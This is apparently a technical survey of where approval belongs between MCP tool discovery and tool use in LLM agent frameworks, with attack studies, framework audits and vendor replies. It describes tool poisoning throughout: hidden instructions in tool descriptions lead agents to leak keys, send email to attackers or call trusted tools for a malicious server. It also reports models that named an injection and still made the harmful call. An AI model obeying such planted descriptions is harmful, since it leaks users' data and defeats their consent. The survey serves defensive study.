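# Approval between tool discovery and tool use in LLM agent frameworks

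## From a tool's description to a tool call

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model acts on the world by calling tools, which are software functions that do things like search a mailbox, query a database or pay a bill. Outside suppliers write many of these tools, and the agent's software finds them by requesting a list from a supplier's program. Often nobody decides whether to trust a newly found tool until the model proposes to use it, and by then the model has already read the supplier's description of it.

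### The agent, the framework and the protocol

A language model by itself only produces text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how the model emits a call with parameters and the surrounding system, which holds the code, service addresses and credentials, executes it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which the model observes its context (the text it receives at each step) and proposes an action, then the system carries out the action and adds the result to the context for the next step. Many developers use an agent framework, a software library that runs this loop for them. The most widely used framework, LangChain, had 126 million downloads a month in May 2026, according to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026).

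The model generates tool calls while the agent runs, from a context that mixes the user's request with documents, tool results and other text of uncertain origin. A person who wants control over the agent therefore can't review the sequence of calls in advance, but can control what enters the context or which of the resulting calls run.

The main example here is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting tools to LLM applications that dates from late 2024. When its maintainers announced the current version, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol has three roles. The host is the application that the user runs. Servers are outside programs that offer tools. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture*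 (2026) makes the host responsible for controlling which connections exist, enforcing consent and security policy, and combining the material from all clients into one context. A server receives only the information it needs and cannot see the whole conversation or other servers. Approval therefore fits most naturally in the host, or the framework inside it, because the server is the party being judged and each client communicates with only one server.

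A server publishes a definition of each tool. In *Tools* (2026), the tools section of the Model Context Protocol specification, a definition has a name, a description in ordinary language, an input schema that lists the expected parameters, and optional annotations about the tool's behaviour. Clients must treat the annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. The description is the least restricted of these fields. Shaikh and Montaruli note that it has no limit on length or content.

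### One invoice, step by step

Take an invented case. An assistant has a built-in mail tool, `send_mail`. Its user connects it to the server of an outside invoicing company, which offers three tools: `list_invoices`, `get_invoice` and `export_invoices`. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The reply, shortened, looks like this in the protocol version of 28 July 2026:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
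  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "list_invoices",
        "description": "List invoices, newest first",
        "inputSchema": { "type": "object" }
      },
      {
        "name": "get_invoice",
        "description": "Get one invoice by its number",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "number": { "type": "string" } },
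          "required": ["number"]
        }
      },
      {
        "name": "export_invoices",
        "description": "Export all invoices to a file and return a link",
        "inputSchema": { "type": "object" }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000
  }
}
```

This step is discovery. It is easy to confuse with the protocol's `server/discover` request, which returns protocol versions and broad capabilities, such as whether the server offers tools at all. The tool definitions arrive only with `tools/list`. The last field in the reply is a caching hint of 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. The server may change its list later.

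In the next step, exposure, the model receives the tool definitions for the first time, as part of its context. The details depend on the model's supplier. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, OpenAI injects the definitions into the system message, which holds the standing instructions for the conversation, and bills them as input. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the template for Claude models: a fixed introduction, then the tool definitions, then the developer's system prompt. In both cases, the invoicing company's text ends up in the same block as the developer's instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli report that frameworks copy the description into that block verbatim.

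A framework can discover a tool without immediately showing its definition to the model. OpenAI's tool search feature, for example, holds definitions back until the model searches for a suitable tool and loads them. The feature is meant to save context, which long tool lists use up, and OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn. Software that can do this could also hold a definition back until someone has reviewed it.

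Now the user asks the assistant to mail invoice 2041 to the accountant. The model answers with a proposed call. In Anthropic's format this is a block of type `tool_use` that contains an identifier, the tool's name (`get_invoice`) and the arguments (number 2041). At this moment the proposal is still only text. The framework parses it, and the client sends the server the second of the protocol's two central messages:

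```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_invoice",
    "arguments": { "number": "2041" }
  }
}
```

The server runs its code and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Invoice 2041: 1,180.00 EUR, due 30 September" }
    ],
    "isError": false
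  }
}
```

After this invocation, the framework appends the result to the context and calls the model again. The model then proposes a call to `send_mail`, with the accountant's address and the text of the invoice as arguments. The mail tool is part of the assistant, so this call doesn't go over MCP, but the model generates it from the same context as the first call.

### Two places for a decision

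Published accounts of this sequence usually leave approval out. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, divide tool use into eight steps, from loading the descriptions to returning the result, and none of the eight is a decision to trust. The message diagram in the MCP specification has discovery, tool selection and invocation, again with nothing in between. There is room for a decision at two points:

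```text
discovery
   -> [discovery-time approval]
exposure
proposed call
   -> [call-time approval]
invocation
result
```

The specification recommends more human involvement when a tool is called than when it is exposed to the model. It describes tools as "model-controlled" and mandates no particular form of user interaction, but it advises that a human should always be able to deny tool invocations. For exposure, it advises only that applications make clear which tools the model can use. A user may therefore see that `export_invoices` is available without anyone having asked whether it should be.

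The protocol already requires one check between discovering a tool and showing it to the model. A server can mark a parameter so that the client copies its value into an HTTP header, and a client using the protocol's HTTP transport must drop any tool whose marking breaks the format rules. Rejecting a tool before the model sees its description is therefore normal client behaviour, although this check covers only syntax.

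#### What discovery-time approval has to go on

A decision at the first point can be based on the tool's definition and whatever the host knows about the supplier. *MCPShield* (2026) writes the definition as *d* = ⟨name, description, schema⟩ and the arguments of a call at step *t* as *x*<sub>t</sub>. At discovery, *d* exists but *x*<sub>t</sub> does not, and often there is no user request either, because the model receives these definitions before it starts on any task. Someone reviewing `export_invoices` can learn that it writes all invoices to a file and returns a link, but not when the model will call it or what will happen to the link.

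Reviewers can, however, look at the assistant's other tools. In a March post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers argued that risk depends on the whole session, since users combine tools from several servers, and that built-in tools count too. An invoice server is riskier beside `send_mail` than beside a calculator, because the assistant could email the invoices to outsiders. A reviewer who reads only the invoice server's definitions will miss this risk.

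However carefully a model or a person reads a tool's definition, they do not see the code it describes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the visibility gap in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They count a tool as inconsistent if its code does something other than the description claims, or if running it has effects that the description leaves out. Their example is a weather tool that also stores the queried city and reports the query to an analytics service. Using an automated checker built on a language model, they compared 19,200 descriptions from 2,214 servers with the matching code and found 9.93% inconsistent. Most of these descriptions misstated what the tool does, most often by promising more than the code delivers, so the figure does not estimate how many tools are malicious. Anyone who approves a definition is still accepting the supplier's account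 of the tool, because the definition of `get_invoice` would look the same if the tool secretly logged every query.

#### What call-time approval adds, and what comes too late

At the second point, the reviewer can also see the call's arguments. They show that the model wants invoice 2041 rather than the entire archive, and that the mail is going to the accountant's address. The reviewer could not have spotted a wrong recipient earlier. Software outside the framework can also easily intercept calls at this point. *ToolMinimize* (2026), a system that strips unnecessary personal data from tool calls, intercepts each call after the model has built the arguments and before anything runs, and it needs no change to the model, the framework or the tools. However, the reviewer has to decide on each call, and a single request may set off 5 to 20 of them.

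By now the model has read every definition in its context, including those of tools it will never call. This reading partly shapes the arguments it writes, and *MCPShield* describes the agent as composing them under the guidance of the description. If a supplier has hidden instructions to the model in a description, which security researchers call tool poisoning, the harm may occur in a call to a different tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) warned that a server can manipulate the model this way even if the model never invokes it. In the invoice case, text in the definition of `export_invoices` could change what the model puts into `send_mail`. The person approving the mail would see a proposed message from the assistant's own tool, with nothing to connect it to the invoicing company.

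Some controls look like discovery-time approval but act only on calls. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting limits which tools the model can call but keeps the descriptions of all its tools in the context, so that the cached prompt can be reused. The current version of MCP puts the tool's name in an HTTP header, so that a gateway (a program that relays traffic between client and server) can authorize a call without reading the message body. A gateway that reads only this header can identify a call to `get_invoice` but not the invoice requested.

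Telling the model which tools it may use is weaker than either kind of approval, because it neither removes forbidden tools from the context nor blocks calls to them. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested this on 200 tasks with three models. The models chose forbidden tools at rates of 48% to 68.5% without guidance, and up to 37.0% when the prompt listed the permitted tools. In each task, the forbidden tool was deliberately the best fit for the request, so everyday rates are probably lower. The paper proposes a proxy that removes unauthorized tools from the list before the model receives it and checks authorization again when the model calls a tool.

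### Authentication, authorization and sandboxing

Approval is easy to mistake for three other safeguards, all of which an agent may have while nobody has approved anything.

Authentication establishes who the server is, but the invoicing company can prove that the server is its own and still publish a careless or manipulative description. Authentication also can't be assumed. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey in which 40.55% of 7,973 remote MCP servers had none. The name a server gives itself is not a substitute, because the MCP specification does not guarantee that such names are unique and advises clients not to rely on them to tell servers apart.

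Authorization determines what an identity may do. An MCP server may tailor its `tools/list` reply to the caller's permissions, so that a junior clerk's login returns `list_invoices` and `get_invoice`, while a manager's login also returns `export_invoices`. The invoicing company sets these permissions to protect its data from unauthorized access. Approval has to come from the caller's side, because its purpose is to protect the caller from the wrong tools. For example, a manager who is authorized to export the archive may still not want an assistant to be able to do so.

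Sandboxing limits what running code can reach, and it can be combined with approval. According to the release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an MCP extension lets servers supply small graphical interfaces, which the host displays in a sandboxed frame. Any action that starts there still goes through the same consent path as a direct tool call. Servers declare these interfaces ahead of time, so the host can review them before anything runs, which is close to discovery-time approval for interfaces. However, sandboxing a server does not contain its tool descriptions. Even if the invoice server ran in a perfectly sealed container, its description would still reach the host as ordinary text and enter the context of a model that can send mail.

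## What tool descriptions can do before anyone approves them

Tool poisoning works because every definition in the context can influence the model's next call. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MINDGUARD*, write the model's choice as a function:

(*T*<sub>c</sub>, *A*<sub>c</sub>) = *F*(*Q*, *T*<sub>all</sub>)

Here *T*<sub>c</sub> is the tool the model calls, *A*<sub>c</sub> the arguments it fills in, *Q* the user's request and *T*<sub>all</sub> the set of all registered tools, both trusted and malicious.

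A poisoned definition can change the model's tool calls in two ways. The model may call a tool unrelated to the request. For example, when a user asks for invoice 2041, the assistant might first open a private file because text in the definition of `export_invoices` presents this as a required step. Or the model may call the right tool with the wrong arguments, such as a stranger's address in `send_mail`. In both cases, a log of executed calls would show only ordinary use of the assistant's own tools.

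Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, where someone who lacks a privilege gets a program to use its own privilege for them. The invoicing company has no access to the user's mailbox, but the assistant does.

Some evidence of the influence also comes from inside the models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined attention scores, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each part of its context. In poisoned calls, the scores were unusually high for the description of a tool the model did not call, and low for the user's request. The researchers treat this as a practical signal and do not claim that it fully explains the model's choice.

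### From one client to a benchmark

The name "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. The company's researchers gave Cursor, a coding assistant that connects to MCP servers, a tool for adding two numbers, with hidden instructions in the tool's description. Cursor read the user's private login keys and a configuration file, then passed the contents to the malicious server as an extra argument. Cursor did ask the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a simplified summary, and even the expanded view left out the stolen key.

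In the second experiment, Invariant Labs connected the assistant to both the malicious server and a trusted server with a mail tool. The assistant then sent all emails to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. It never mentioned the change, which appeared only in the arguments of the call. Invariant Labs also warned that a supplier could change a description after the user had approved it.

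Two demonstrations on one product show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. Invariant also sold security tools for agents, so it had an interest in the problem. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made an early large count of how often such attacks succeed in *MCPTox*, a benchmark built on 45 real MCP servers and 353 of their tools. For each test case, they added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine list, gave the model a harmless request and recorded the calls it proposed. They counted an attack as successful only if the model proposed a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the malicious action. An attempt to call the poisoned tool itself counted as a failed attack.

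The average attack success rate was 36.5% across 20 agents (16 models, four of which were tested in two modes). The highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most successful type of attack, at 46.7%, altered the arguments of a call that the user wanted. The models seldom recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases.

Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often easier to manipulate, which they attribute to better instruction-following. Attacks on Qwen3-8b, a small open model, succeeded 14.0% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 41.8% with it on. They also put malicious text from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that plants instructions in tool results, into tool descriptions. It worked on the same model in at most 0.1% of cases. Success rates for attacks through tool results are therefore a poor guide to success rates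 for attacks through descriptions.

Inspect Evals still lists the benchmark on its *MCPTox* page, in an externally maintained version that uses another model to judge success. The original figures are limited because they count calls that models proposed but that never ran, and because suppliers have since replaced those models.

### A test in which the tools ran

Shaikh and Montaruli addressed both limits and also varied the framework. Their 12 configurations were 11 agent frameworks and OpenAI's programming interface with no framework. They tested each configuration with 18 models from nine suppliers on 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 12 × 18 × 45 = 9,720 combinations. They ran the tests on 22–24 July 2026.

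In each cell, the agent connected to two MCP servers. The legitimate one offered three tools for files and two for sending web requests, and the malicious one offered the poisoned tools. A shared folder contained a planted file with a unique secret. A "canary" web server stood in for the attacker's and logged every request it received. The user then gave the agent an ordinary task.

A cell counted as vulnerable if either of two checks found a hit. The first looked for the canary server's address, the secret or access to the planted file in the calls the framework dispatched. The second looked in the canary server's log for requests that arrived while the cell was running. If the model wrote a malicious call but the framework never dispatched it, the cell counted as resistant.

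The attack succeeded in 2,113 cells and failed in 7,102. The overall attack success rate leaves out the 237 cells that ended in an error and the 268 that the researchers skipped:

2,113 / (2,113 + 7,102) = 22.9%

Counting every error as a failed attack would lower the rate to 22.4%, and counting every error as a success would raise it to 24.9%. The researchers also reviewed 1,259 transcripts by hand, and a second complete run gave an overall rate within 0.1 percentage points of the first. The measurement is stable, then, but "success" covers outcomes of very different severity:

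| Strongest evidence in the cell | Cells | Share of successes |
|---|---:|---:|
| A malicious call was dispatched, but nothing reached the canary server | 1,371 | 64.9% |
| A request reached the canary server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The secret reached the canary server | 255 | 12.1% |

Verified theft therefore occurred in 255 of the 9,215 cells with a verdict, or 2.8%. This probably understates the danger. In 1,067 of the 1,371 cells in the first row, the model called one of the malicious server's own tools and put the canary address in the arguments. The tool was a dummy that only recorded the call, but a real attacker running that server would already have received whatever the arguments contained.

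In these 1,067 cells, about half of all successes, the call named a tool from the untrusted server, which a person approving calls could have noticed. The 742 cells in the other two rows are harder to catch. Only the legitimate server's web tools could reach the canary server, so the agent must have used a trusted tool on the attacker's behalf. Microsoft's incident response team also warned in June 2026 that a poisoned description can make an agent leak data through approved tool calls, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026).

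Most of the scenarios put ordinary instructions in the description field, and these succeeded in 27.2% of cells. Text hidden in invisible characters succeeded in none of 209 cells. A reviewer could see most of the text that worked, provided that the software displayed the full definition.

### Models and frameworks compared

The choice of model made an enormous difference:

| Attack success rate | Models |
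|---|---|
| Under 5% | Claude Fable 5 (0.4%), Claude Opus 4.8 (1.5%), Claude Sonnet 5 (1.9%), DeepSeek-R1 (3.6%), Gemma 3 27B (4.1%) |
| 12% to 15% | GPT-5.5 (12.4%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (12.5%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (14.5%) |
| 21% to 35% | Mistral Large 2 (21.6%), GLM-5 (24.3%), Llama 4 Scout (28.1%), Qwen3-Next-80B (29.8%), Ministral 3 14B (34.3%) |
| 38% to 50% | GPT-OSS-120B (38.1%), Mistral Large 3 (43.7%), DeepSeek-V3.2 (44.0%), Llama 4 Maverick (44.1%), Amazon Nova Pro (49.7%) |

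Nine of the 12 configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, pooled across all models. The raw OpenAI interface was among them, at 25.3%, so adding a framework usually made little difference to the pooled rate. This fits the paper's code audit, which found no framework that deliberately checks descriptions for poisoning. *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) cites a similar result from a separate set of 60,112 safety evaluations, in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation in scores.

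The framework can still matter for individual models, because pooling averages over the models and opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose that framework A has a success rate of 10% with one model and 40% with another, and framework B has the reverse. Both average 25%, but for each model the rates differ fourfold between frameworks. To look for such effects, Shaikh and Montaruli compared each model's rates across the nine similar configurations. The gap between a model's highest and lowest rates had a median of 10.2 percentage points, and ranged from zero for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 to 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick.

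Some of that median gap may be chance. Each model was tested on at most 45 scenarios per framework, so 10.2 percentage points is only four or five scenarios, and 6.5% of individual verdicts changed between the two complete runs. The gap for Llama 4 Maverick is about 16 scenarios, which is hard to explain by chance.

Finished applications seem to differ more than frameworks do. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) compares seven MCP clients and reports that Claude Desktop has strong guardrails while Cursor is highly susceptible. An application can add warnings, show a call's arguments or restrict what runs, even if the underlying framework does none of this. However, applications also come with different models, so comparing products does not isolate the effect of these features.

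### Three outliers, none of which reads descriptions

Pydantic AI, AG2 and smolagents fell outside the main group.

Attacks on Pydantic AI had a success rate of 16.6%. The framework does not allow two tools with the same name, and in 14 of the 45 scenarios the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool. Registration therefore failed in 250 cells, which the researchers scored as resistant although no model had run. Without these cells, the rate is 25.0% (123 of 492), about the same as for the other frameworks. The rule blocks one real form of attack before the model reads anything, so it is the closest thing in the study to discovery-time approval. But it checks only names, and a supplier can get past it by choosing an unused one.

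This result also depends on a choice in the test software. The MCP adapters for LangChain, LlamaIndex, Google ADK, DSPy and smolagents either failed on the duplicate names or dropped one of the definitions. To keep the tests running, the researchers merged the two tool lists beforehand and kept the malicious definition whenever names clashed. This is a reasonable way to test what a poisoned definition does once the model sees it, but in up to 14 scenarios, the results for these five frameworks do not show what a developer would have encountered without the workaround.

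AG2's rate was only 4.6%, and no request from it reached the canary server. The models still produced the malicious calls, but AG2's execution component rarely completed them. Shaikh and Montaruli therefore warn against choosing AG2 as a hardened framework, since the same calls would get through if the tools were connected differently. Han objects more generally that a single success rate doesn't show whether the model refused or a later layer stopped the action. AG2 is a clear example, because MCPTox's method, which counts intended calls, would probably have given it a much worse score.

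With smolagents, the rate moved in the opposite direction, to 34.4%. The framework presents tools to the model as Python objects with explanatory text, and the model writes code that uses them. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that this format bypasses safety training based on more conventional tool definitions. They did not test that explanation separately, for instance by presenting the same tools in both formats within one framework.

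### What the numbers imply for an approval step

For the most resistant models, the case for an approval step is weaker than the overall figure of 22.9% suggests. The attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 of 530 cells, and the model explicitly refused in 223, citing the poisoned description. That refusal rate is much higher than the rates under 3% in MCPTox. The newer Claude models also show that more capable models are not necessarily easier to manipulate, although Mistral Large 3 did worse than both its predecessor and the much smaller Ministral.

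A model can also recognise an attack and still follow it. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only 10 cells, but in four of them it described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

DeepSeek-R1's results varied widely between tests. Attacks on it succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% of the time in the later study. The two studies used different scenarios, presented the tools differently and defined success differently. DeepSeek-R1 may also have rarely completed tool calls of any kind in the later set-up. Shaikh and Montaruli did not run the same tasks with harmless definitions, so we can't tell from their data whether the model resisted the attacks or struggled to use tools.

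Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, discovered a worse problem when they audited their own MCP experiment. Their grading program could label a case a successful attack only if the definitions were poisoned. The same behaviour could therefore pass as normal in one condition and count as an attack in the other. They now require that the grade *f* stay the same when the behaviour *B* is fixed and only the experimental condition *T* changes:

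*f*(*B*, *T*<sub>0</sub>) = *f*(*B*, *T*<sub>1</sub>)

When Ahmed and Abbas regraded their data on behaviour alone, 58 supposed attacks or attempts turned out to be authorised, harmless completions. Only three verified data transfers and one case of unauthorised forwarding remained.

Most of Shaikh and Montaruli's evidence holds up against this concern, because an ordinary task gives an agent no reason to contact the canary server. The weakest evidence comes from 290 cells in which the agent read the planted file but sent nothing over the network. An agent exploring the folder might have opened the same file, and a run with harmless definitions would have shown how often that happens.

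The low rates may not hold against new attacks either. The scenarios came from published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that some models may have seen similar examples in training. Fixed scenarios are also easier to resist than text written for a particular target. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used automated tuning to raise the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo from 48.2% to 84.2%. Nobody has shown a comparable increase on the newest Claude models, but an attacker who finds one scenario that works can keep using it, whatever the average rate.

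A model's resistance to a malicious tool can also depend on what else is in its context. Han tested such a tool on models from three Chinese suppliers, and they complied at least partly with the attack in 90.6% of cases. Adding a label with instructions to inspect the tool's code first, and to refuse if that wasn't possible, reduced this to 9.4%. Han then added a false memory that the user had already approved the tool, and the figure rose to 61.7%. A false claim of approval in the context can evidently undo much of a model's caution.

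None of these studies measured what discovery-time approval would achieve. In Shaikh and Montaruli's data, no cell had an approval step, so the results describe the exposure that such a step would address. Suppose that attacks succeed at a rate *p* without approval, and that reviewers reject a share *r* of the poisoned definitions. If they are equally likely to reject effective and ineffective ones, the remaining success rate is:

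*p*(1 − *r*)

The study estimates *p* but not *r*. Even perfect review could prevent successful attacks in only 0.4% of cases on Claude Fable 5, compared with 49.7% on Amazon Nova Pro. A company that uses only the most resistant models might reasonably decide that reviewing every definition isn't worth the delay, particularly if its agents handle nothing sensitive. Skipping review would be riskier for a company that lets its developers switch models, because a change of settings could replace a resistant model with a vulnerable one.

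The value of *r* depends on how approval works in practice. The study assumes that the malicious server is already in the user's configuration, which usually means someone chose to install it. Approval would reduce the risk only if reviewing the definitions caught something that person had missed.

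## Why frameworks pass tool descriptions straight to the model

Besides running attacks, Shaikh and Montaruli read the source code of the 11 frameworks to trace how a tool description gets from the server's reply to the model's context. No framework checked the description along the way. They cite the exact line of code that passes it through for eight frameworks, and the function or class for the other three. OpenAI's raw interface, which has no framework code to audit, served as a baseline.

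| Framework | Version audited | How the test connected two servers |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 1.5.0 (core package) | Merged tool lists |
| LlamaIndex | 0.14.23 (core package) | Merged tool lists |
| Google ADK | 2.5.0 | Merged tool lists |
| DSPy | 3.2.1 | Merged tool lists |
| smolagents | 1.26.0 | Merged tool lists |
| Pydantic AI | 2.14.1 | Registered both servers |
| CrewAI | 1.15.5 | Registered both servers |
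| Agno | 2.8.0 | Registered both servers |
| AG2 | 0.14.0 | Registered both servers |
| Semantic Kernel | 1.44.0 | Registered both servers |
| Haystack | 3.0.0 | Registered both servers |

No framework checked tool descriptions for embedded instructions, false claims of authority, encoded text, web addresses or unusual length. None offered a configurable list of permitted descriptions. None compared a server's tool list with the previous one, so a supplier could change a definition without the framework detecting it.

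Some features that look like defences don't stop a harmful tool description from reaching the model. Agno can ask the user to confirm a call, but only after the model has read the tool's description. smolagents can run code in a sandbox, which doesn't keep the description out of the model's context. Pydantic AI checks that a tool's schema has a valid structure but treats the description as plain text.

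Tool names get more scrutiny than descriptions. One attack scenario used a tool name containing invalid characters. AG2's own check refused it, and Amazon Bedrock, which supplied the models, refused it for seven other frameworks. Like MCP's check on header markings, these refusals concerned only the form of the definition.

The audit covers only the versions in the table, and later releases may differ. LangChain now includes MCP support in its main package, as a beta that replaces a separate adapter package. According to its release notes, each tool carries information about its origin, which developers can use to require approval for destructive tools. For the JavaScript version, LangChain (2026) lists a beta component that classifies tool calls and blocks risky ones. As LangChain describes them, both features control tool calls but don't require a decision before the model reads a tool's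 description.

### Where a LangChain application could step in

LangChain's guide to Model Context Protocol tools shows how a definition travels from the server to the agent. Applied to the invoicing example, the code comes down to this:

```python
async with MCPAdapter(invoice_server) as adapter:
    found = await adapter.list_tools()
    agent = create_agent(model, found + [send_mail])
```

`MCPAdapter` connects to the server, and `list_tools()` fetches the tool definitions and converts each one into an ordinary LangChain tool. `create_agent` then builds an agent with whatever tools the developer passes to it, and the model receives their definitions when the agent runs.

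Between the second and third lines, the application holds the complete list and the model has seen none of it. A developer could put a review there:

```python
    approved = [tool for tool in found if is_approved(tool)]
    agent = create_agent(model, approved + [send_mail])
```

The function `is_approved` is invented, so the developer would have to write it, decide who reviews the tools and store the answers. A developer who leaves it out gets no warning, because `create_agent` accepts an outside supplier's tool just as it accepts the application's own.

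LangChain has no state for a tool that the application has found but does not yet trust. Once the adapter has converted `get_invoice`, the result is a LangChain tool just like `send_mail`. If unreviewed tools had a separate state, forgetting the review could cause an error instead of silently exposing them to the model.

The adapter can keep the server's name and version and the supplier's annotations with a converted tool, but all these fields are optional and the server supplies their values. An example in the guide uses the annotations to pause the agent before it calls any tool the server has marked as destructive. If the mark is missing, the example treats the tool as harmless. The invoicing company could therefore offer a tool that deletes invoices, omit the mark, and have the agent call it without asking anyone.

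Annotations are only as reliable as the server that supplies them, so the pause in this example is a sound safeguard only if someone has already decided to trust that server. LangChain leaves that decision to the developer.

### Registering a server directly

In the tests of Pydantic AI, by contrast, the application registered each server as a set of tools, and the framework collected the definitions itself. This takes less work, but by default the application no longer gets the list of tools before the model does. To review the tools first, a developer would have to fetch the list separately or intervene inside the framework's process.

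On the other hand, direct registration gives the framework a place to enforce rules. Pydantic AI enforces its ban on duplicate tool names there, so the developer doesn't have to remember to call a checking function. A framework could enforce an approval requirement at the same point. This would be easier in Pydantic AI than in LangChain, whose design instead makes it easier for a careful developer to add a review.

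### Engineering reasons for the gap

Shaikh and Montaruli argue that the gap exists because vendors leave the job to others and nobody faces commercial or legal pressure to take it on, not because the job is technically difficult. The vendors' replies support the point about responsibility. Still, the way these libraries work makes an approval step awkward, for several reasons. These reasons are inferences from the software's documented behaviour, and none appears in the replies that Shaikh and Montaruli quote.

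The most obvious reason is that a library has no user interface. LangChain can't show a dialog because it may be running inside a desktop program, a website or a scheduled job. This makes approval harder but not impossible. When a server needs information from the user during a call, LangChain already pauses the agent so that the application can ask the user and resume the run with the answer. This feature is on by default, but LangChain has no similar step for the user to approve or reject the server's tools.

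LangChain's pause stops a run that has already started and saves its state so that it can continue later. That pause would be hard to reuse at discovery, because the developer supplies the tools when constructing the agent. When `list_tools()` returns, there is no agent yet, and so no run to pause. To support a pause at this earlier point, a framework's developers would have to design a separate mechanism.

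Many agents also run on servers with nobody watching. Suppose a company's agent reconciles invoices every night. If the framework required approval for a new tool, the agent would have to stop until morning, continue without the tool, or approve it automatically. To avoid this, someone would have to decide in advance, and the framework would need somewhere to store the decision.

Speed is a stronger argument against human review than against automatic checks. All the tested frameworks request the tool list at most once per session, and Shaikh and Montaruli argue that an automatic check at that point would add negligible delay. LangChain promotes caching tool lists because even this one request delays the start of every run. A vendor trying to avoid that delay is unlikely to make every run wait for human review.

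Another possible reason, though a weaker one than it seems, is that converting a definition into the framework's own format erases its origin and leaves a reviewer nothing to judge. LangChain keeps the optional origin data and can give each server's tools their own namespace when an application connects to several servers. The application also has the address it connected to. The problem does occur elsewhere, however. Several frameworks replaced tool names with hashes in their transcripts, and Shaikh and Montaruli needed the malicious server's own log to count the attacks correctly.

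### What the specification requires

The official Model Context Protocol specification includes the principle that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" is in lower case, so it is not a formal requirement. The same page gives "must" and "should" their formal meaning only when they appear in capitals. MUST then marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. The page also says that the protocol "cannot enforce" its principles, and that implementors SHOULD build consent flows into their applications.

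The table combines these principles with the Model Context Protocol rules for tools and the project's separate security guide:

| Provision | Wording | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Get consent before a one-click installation of a local server | MUST | Before discovery |
| Drop tools with faulty header markings (HTTP transport) | MUST | Before exposure |
| Treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | MUST | From discovery on |
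| Make clear which tools the model can see | SHOULD | At exposure |
| Keep a human in the loop who can deny calls | SHOULD | At the call |
| Show the call's inputs to the user | SHOULD | Before the call runs |
| Get explicit consent before invoking any tool | "must" | Before the call runs |
| Users understand each tool before authorizing its use | "should" | Before authorization |

A host can comply with every MUST in this table while sending every description to the model unread. The rule on annotations comes closest to covering descriptions. A broader version on the specification's overview page treats "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations" as untrusted, but it uses a lower-case "should". The binding version covers only annotations, and neither version specifies what a client must do with text it doesn't trust.

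The consent rule for installation is much more detailed. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a client that offers one-click setup of a local server to show the exact, full command it is about to run, warn that the command executes code, and wait for the user's explicit approval. The proposal behind the rule, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, cites existing consent dialogs in the code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor. In some cases, therefore, users make a decision before discovery. But they approve the command without seeing any tool descriptions, because a server has to be running before it can send its tool list.

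The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol does not require anyone to compare a new tool list with the old one or to approve it. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers must now state how long a tool list stays fresh, and clients can subscribe to notices of changes. The specification's sentences on consent for tools did not change.

A new rule that forbids servers from varying their tool lists between connections could make review easier. If a company's security team reviews an honest server's list, employees with the same permissions should receive the same tools until the supplier updates them. A malicious server could still break the rule.

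The specification contains normative security requirements, the capitalised rules in the table, although Mohiuddin claims in an Internet-Draft (a working document published through the Internet's main standards body) that it has none. Shaikh and Montaruli make the narrower claim that the specification has no mandatory requirements for handling tool descriptions. They cite the November 2024 version, but their claim still appears to hold for the text of descriptions.

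### The vendors' replies

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them:

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of the MCP software kit | Changed definitions | Hosts should review tool calls |
| LangChain | Authenticity of the data | The library should pass on exactly what the server provides |
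| LangChain | Missing validation of call arguments | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changes to a tool's schema | AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted |
| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | The user has configured the server as trusted |

Microsoft's reply concerns its own AutoGen project. The attack tests used AG2, an independent offshoot run by its community, so the reply doesn't represent AG2's developers. The vendors that rejected the reports denied having a vulnerability, but they didn't necessarily refuse to add an approval feature, and only the report to deepset was specifically about tool poisoning.

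Each reply has a reasonable argument behind it, but all of them are harder to defend when a user installs a server from an outside supplier, such as the invoicing company.

#### Faithful transport

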